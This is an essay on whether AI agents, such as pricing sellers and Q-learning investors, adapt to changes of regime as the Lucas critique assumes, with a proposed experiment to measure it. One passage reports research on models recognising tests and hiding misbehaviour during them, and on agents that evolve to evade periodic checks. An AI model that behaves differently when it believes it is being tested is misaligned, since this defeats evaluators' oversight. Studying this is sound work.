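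A market can also adapt without any single agent changing, if owners drop the agents that earn least. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this kind of selection with two faster processes, in which agents pass on what they have learned or search for improvements. In its model, the probability of one condition rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. Selection alone takes many more generations when few agents suit the new conditions at first, but the starting number matters much less with either of the faster processes. As a hypothetical example of selection alone, if well-suited sellers doubled in number relative to the rest each month, they would need about three months to grow from a tenth of the market to half of it, but ten months if they started at one in a thousand. Owners of AI agents can copy a successful prompt in minutes, so they will rarely have to wait for selection.

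### Learning by trial and reward

Systems that learn only from rewards can take a very long time to respond to a new regime. Shi (2022), in *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?*, simulated a household that learned by trial and error how much to spend and how much money to hold. The central bank then raised its inflation target from 2% to 10% without telling the household. For 600 to 700 periods, the household held about as much money as before, and its consumption was 40% lower. It then adjusted and ended up close to what rational expectations would predict.

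Households that experimented more adjusted sooner. A household that had never lived through such a change took about 1,000 periods to adjust, longer than households that had. Shi chose the levels of experimentation arbitrarily and used an algorithm from 2015, so the exact delays mean little for current systems. How long the delays last in calendar time also depends on how often an agent acts. If a period is a quarter of a year, 600 periods last 150 years, but a trading program that acts every second completes them in ten minutes. People may take a long time to notice a real but modest change of policy, as Kitagawa and Martinalli point out, and they can't gain experience faster by acting every second.

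Learning from rewards can also change a strategy when the regime stays the same. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied this in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, using a game about runs on an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can withdraw early and receive 1. Those who stay receive up to twice the fund's strength, a number between 0.4 and 1. The fund must sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so staying pays less as more of them leave. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws and 0.79 if the other 29 do. Investors should withdraw if the strength is below 0.5 and stay if it is above 0.77, whatever the others do. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria.

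The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. Some used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The researchers trained these investors in 25 separate runs of 500,000 rounds each. The others were copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which read a description of the game and chose an action.

They then made the fund's payout random while keeping its average the same. At a strength of 0.8, for example, the fund had paid 1.6 for certain when nobody withdrew, and it now paid 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. An investor who cares only about the average should ignore this change. The language models' decisions barely changed, but the Q-learners began to withdraw even at strengths well above 0.77, where staying was always better.

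The cause is that each Q-learner moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards every new payoff. If the estimate for staying is 1.6, five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the safe payoff of 1. At a strength of 0.8, the probability of five straight defaults is only about 1 in 3,000, but they will happen several times in a run this long. The investor then withdraws and seldom stays again to discover its mistake. With a step half as large, the estimate would fall below 1 only after ten defaults in a row, and the probability of that is 1 in ten million.

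Anand and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the step size. At a strength of 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and later drifted back to withdrawing. The fastest learners drifted first, and the slowest were still staying when the experiment ended. Neither the fund nor its rules changed during a run, although an investigator who saw withdrawals begin halfway through would naturally look for such a change.

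The language models responded to new rules much faster, since a few extra lines of text were enough. In one version of the game, each investor received its own noisy estimate of the fund's strength, and the prompt explained how these estimates arose. The models then withdrew at a cut-off close to the one game theory predicts. Anand and colleagues describe language models as adapting "instantaneously" to new information. But each investor was a fresh call to the model with a single set of rules in its prompt, so the study never changed the rules for a model that had already been playing under the old ones.

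### When the rules change midway

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, tested eight models on tasks whose rules changed partway through. For each case, in a setting such as finance or healthcare, an agent saw several measurements and picked one of four actions, from mild to drastic. A hidden rule determined which action was best, and the agent could try out made-up cases to learn it. The rule then changed without notice to the agent, so that a different measurement replaced one that had mattered and a third began to count in the opposite direction.

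Six of the models lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change, on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. (The other two had scored close to random from the start.) All six recovered some of the loss but ended 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The researchers also asked each agent, before the change and at the end, which measurements mattered and in which direction. The agent gave the same answer both times in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and in 65.6% of those with GPT-6 Luna.

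Agents more often noticed that a new measurement mattered than that an old one's meaning had reversed. If this carries over to bargaining, a seller might soon notice that a new buyer cares about delivery dates but miss that a quick discount now makes the buyer push harder.

The test is harder than many real jobs in that, by default, it removes past cases and decisions from the agent's context, leaving only the scores and the agent's own experiments. When the researchers left the old cases in, average accuracy over the whole task rose by 9.4 points. Requiring agents to experiment more didn't help, and Wang and colleagues suspect the agents chose uninformative experiments.

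How much an agent adapts also depends on whether anyone announces the change. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, gave seven models pairs of computer tasks. The second task in each pair was the same as the first except for a hidden change, such as a folder the agent could no longer write to. On one set of 140 pairs, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the instructions mentioned the change without saying how to deal with it, the agents recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. Lucas thought people's responses were easier to predict when a government announced its rules, and announcing the change made these agents much more likely to respond to it.

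Agents sometimes noticed a change without adapting to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Skill at the original tasks didn't predict adaptation either. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on those tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse on the altered ones (61.9% against 74.7%).

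Training can make a model more adaptable. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary training improved a small model on both the original tasks and tasks with hidden changes, but widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points. When half of the training tasks contained hidden changes, the gap was 28.6 points, and the model did about as well on the original tasks as it did after ordinary training. So a provider's choice of training tasks can affect how quickly paper sellers adapt, even if the provider has never thought about the paper market.

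Neither benchmark closely resembles the paper market, because in both the agent's results get worse when the rules change. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail. But a seller that charges 100 to a buyer who would pay 106 still makes the sale and sees no sign that anything is wrong. It will discover the extra 6 only if it asks for more, or is told to. We therefore can't use these drops in performance to estimate how quickly sellers would exploit a generous buyer.

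### What agents carry over from the past

A seller's willingness to try a higher price may depend on the prices it remembers. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of memory with 50 GPT-5 agents. Each agent had to predict how many of the group would join an activity at a given price. An agent that joined gained a private benefit, plus a bonus for every other agent that joined. In equilibrium, all the agents expect the same number to join, and that number joins. The number depends only on the current price and the agents' benefits, not on earlier rounds.

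The agents' forecasts depended heavily on earlier rounds. With a large bonus and no history, they typically missed the equilibrium number by 14 agents. When prices had been falling steadily, the typical error was 17 for agents that remembered one round and 5 for those with the longest memory. The order of past prices mattered too. Two of the sequences contained the same six prices in opposite orders, and even with the longest memory the typical error was 13.9 in one and 9.1 in the other. (Liu and colleagues give the length of that memory as 6 rounds in one place and 13 in another, so it is unclear how much history the agents needed.)

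Two groups of identical sellers might charge the same new buyer different prices because they had dealt with earlier buyers in a different order. An operator who clears the sellers' memories to save money could unintentionally change their prices. To predict their prices, an analyst who knew the sellers' goals and the new buyer's rules would still need to know what the sellers remembered.

Past data can also limit what an agent tries. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models chose experiments in batches from seven sets of known results. The models mostly chose experiments similar to those already in their prompts, although they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning. Telling them explicitly to explore made no difference. They explored more when the researchers removed the past results from the prompt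 and let them learn from those results only through a statistical program.

The models' stated beliefs moved too far in response to new results, and about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. A seller with months of sales at 100 in its context might similarly try only prices close to 100, then read too much into the first few replies. That is a guess, because the chemistry stayed the same throughout the study, so Akke and colleagues didn't test how models treat old results after a change of regime. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) also found that agents reuse strategies that have worked before more than people do. In its games, new layouts or characters could slow the agents' learning even when the rules were the same.

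Agents can also change strategy for reasons that theory treats as irrelevant. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't alter the best strategy for an agent that cares only about its average payoff. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that higher stakes moved Claude, Grok, Qwen and Gemini models further from four standard strategies for repeated games, while GPT changed little. In the fund game, fewer of the language models chose the equivalent of withdrawing when Anand and colleagues described the game without mentioning funds or money, although the payoffs were the same. An analyst comparing sellers before and after a new buyer arrives could easily mistake an effect of the buyer's phrasing for a response to its bargaining.

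### Running copies under the new regime

AI agents are easier to study than households because an operator can run copies of them, with their instructions and stored notes, under both the old regime and one that doesn't exist yet.

*EconAI* (2026) used a language model to simulate households and workers. From March 2020 onwards in the simulation, every agent's prompt mentioned that the United States had declared a national emergency over COVID-19, while a comparison run left this out. Unemployment rose sharply and remained higher than in the comparison run through 2021. The experiment shows that one piece of text can change the behaviour of a whole population of agents at once. It is weak evidence that the method can predict the effects of something new, because the model was probably trained on text about what happened after March 2020.

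A long run with copies can show what sellers would write in their notes but, like a replay, it leaves out what their owners would do. To predict the effect of retraining, the operator would need each owner's training process and would have to guess when the owner would use it. She also can't include models that haven't been released yet.

A more serious problem is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the testing organisation Apollo Research and elsewhere, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 1% or 2% of cases. In a later experimental model, the share rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single training run. Recognition seems to affect behaviour, because covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed such remarks from a model's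 reasoning and less common when they inserted them. These figures are a year old and exclude any recognition that the models didn't put into words.

Tests may still be useful if an AI system occasionally recognises them, but they can become almost worthless if it usually does. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. A misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. After the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. This calculation treats the assistant's strategy as fixed, the assumption Lucas criticised in economic models. If a misaligned assistant always recognises a test and behaves well in it, passing is no evidence of alignment, and the probability of misalignment stays at 50%. If it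 recognises nine tests in ten, the probability falls only to 27%.

An agent can adapt to a test without reasoning about it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast replication but checked for it only in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

The operator in the paper market could partly check whether the test setting distorts her copies' prices by running the copies against the old buyer and comparing their prices with real invoices. If the prices match, the distortion is probably small, though a model might still treat an unfamiliar buyer as a sign of a test. The risk is probably smaller for prices than for safety, because a selling agent usually has little to gain from hiding what it would charge, while a misaligned agent has good reason to hide sabotage.

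### Which agents fit Lucas's assumption?

Lucas's argument applies best to agents that learn of a new regime and then choose a good strategy for it. Among AI agents, the closest match is a language-model agent that has a clear goal and reads an accurate description of the new rules. Systems that their owners often retrain on profit, such as pricing algorithms that learn from one another's prices, may also fit if they keep experimenting. Even these may not reach the best strategy, as the Q-learning investors show.

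Other agents adapt too little for the Lucas critique to matter much. Last month's data should still describe an AI seller well if its weights are fixed, it keeps no notes between sales, and nobody tells it about the new buyer. The same may be true of a seller that keeps notes but never tries a higher price. How long the data stay accurate depends on the seller's owner and its model's provider.

The evidence that agents change strategy for reasons unrelated to adaptation is at least as strong as the evidence that they adapt well. Q-learners drifted after runs of bad luck, and language models responded to wording, the size of the stakes and the order of past prices. We can't explain these shifts by working out the best response to a new regime or predict them from old data.

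One selling agent might ignore a new buyer in March, raise its price in April after its owner adds a line to the prompt, and lower it in May because the provider has updated the model. A claim about what the buyer caused therefore needs a date and a record of the seller's prompts and model versions up to that date.

None of these studies changed the regime for deployed agents whose owners were free to update them. An experiment that did could divide a large number of separate paper markets at random into four groups. Half of the markets would get the new buyer and half would keep the old one. Within each half, some sellers would keep the same model, prompt and stored notes throughout, while the others could change in any way their owners liked. The markets have to be separate so that sellers who raise their prices in one don't affect prices in another. After six months, the average prices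 might look like this:

| | Sellers held fixed | Sellers free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Old buyer | 100 | 101 |
| New buyer | 98 | 106 |

If sellers don't change, the new buyer lowers the price by 2. Letting them change adds 8 to the price with the new buyer, but it would add 1 even with the old buyer, because of model updates and other changes that would have happened anyway. Adaptation to the new buyer therefore accounts for 7 of the 8. Comparing the firm's prices before and after the swap would show a rise of 6, which overstates the buyer's effect by 1.

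The experiment should also measure speed. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes timing how long agents take to regain 90% of their earlier performance after a change. This wouldn't work for a seller whose sales never fell, so the firm should instead send every seller the same set of offers each week and record when its answers change. The firm could announce the swap in half of the markets with the new buyer, to see how much sooner informed sellers respond. The trial should run for months, to give owners time to retrain and to show whether small differences in adaptation matter more over time. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the ranking of models changed as its game boards grew, and suggests that such differences matter more in longer games.

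If the sellers that are free to change end up near the price predicted from their owners' goals and costs, Lucas's approach works for these agents. The weekly answers would show how soon they get there. If their prices hardly differ from those of the fixed sellers, old data is good enough for that period. If they change a great deal but settle at prices that no theory predicted, the firm could learn what its buyer causes only by running trials like this one and repeating them after every major model update.
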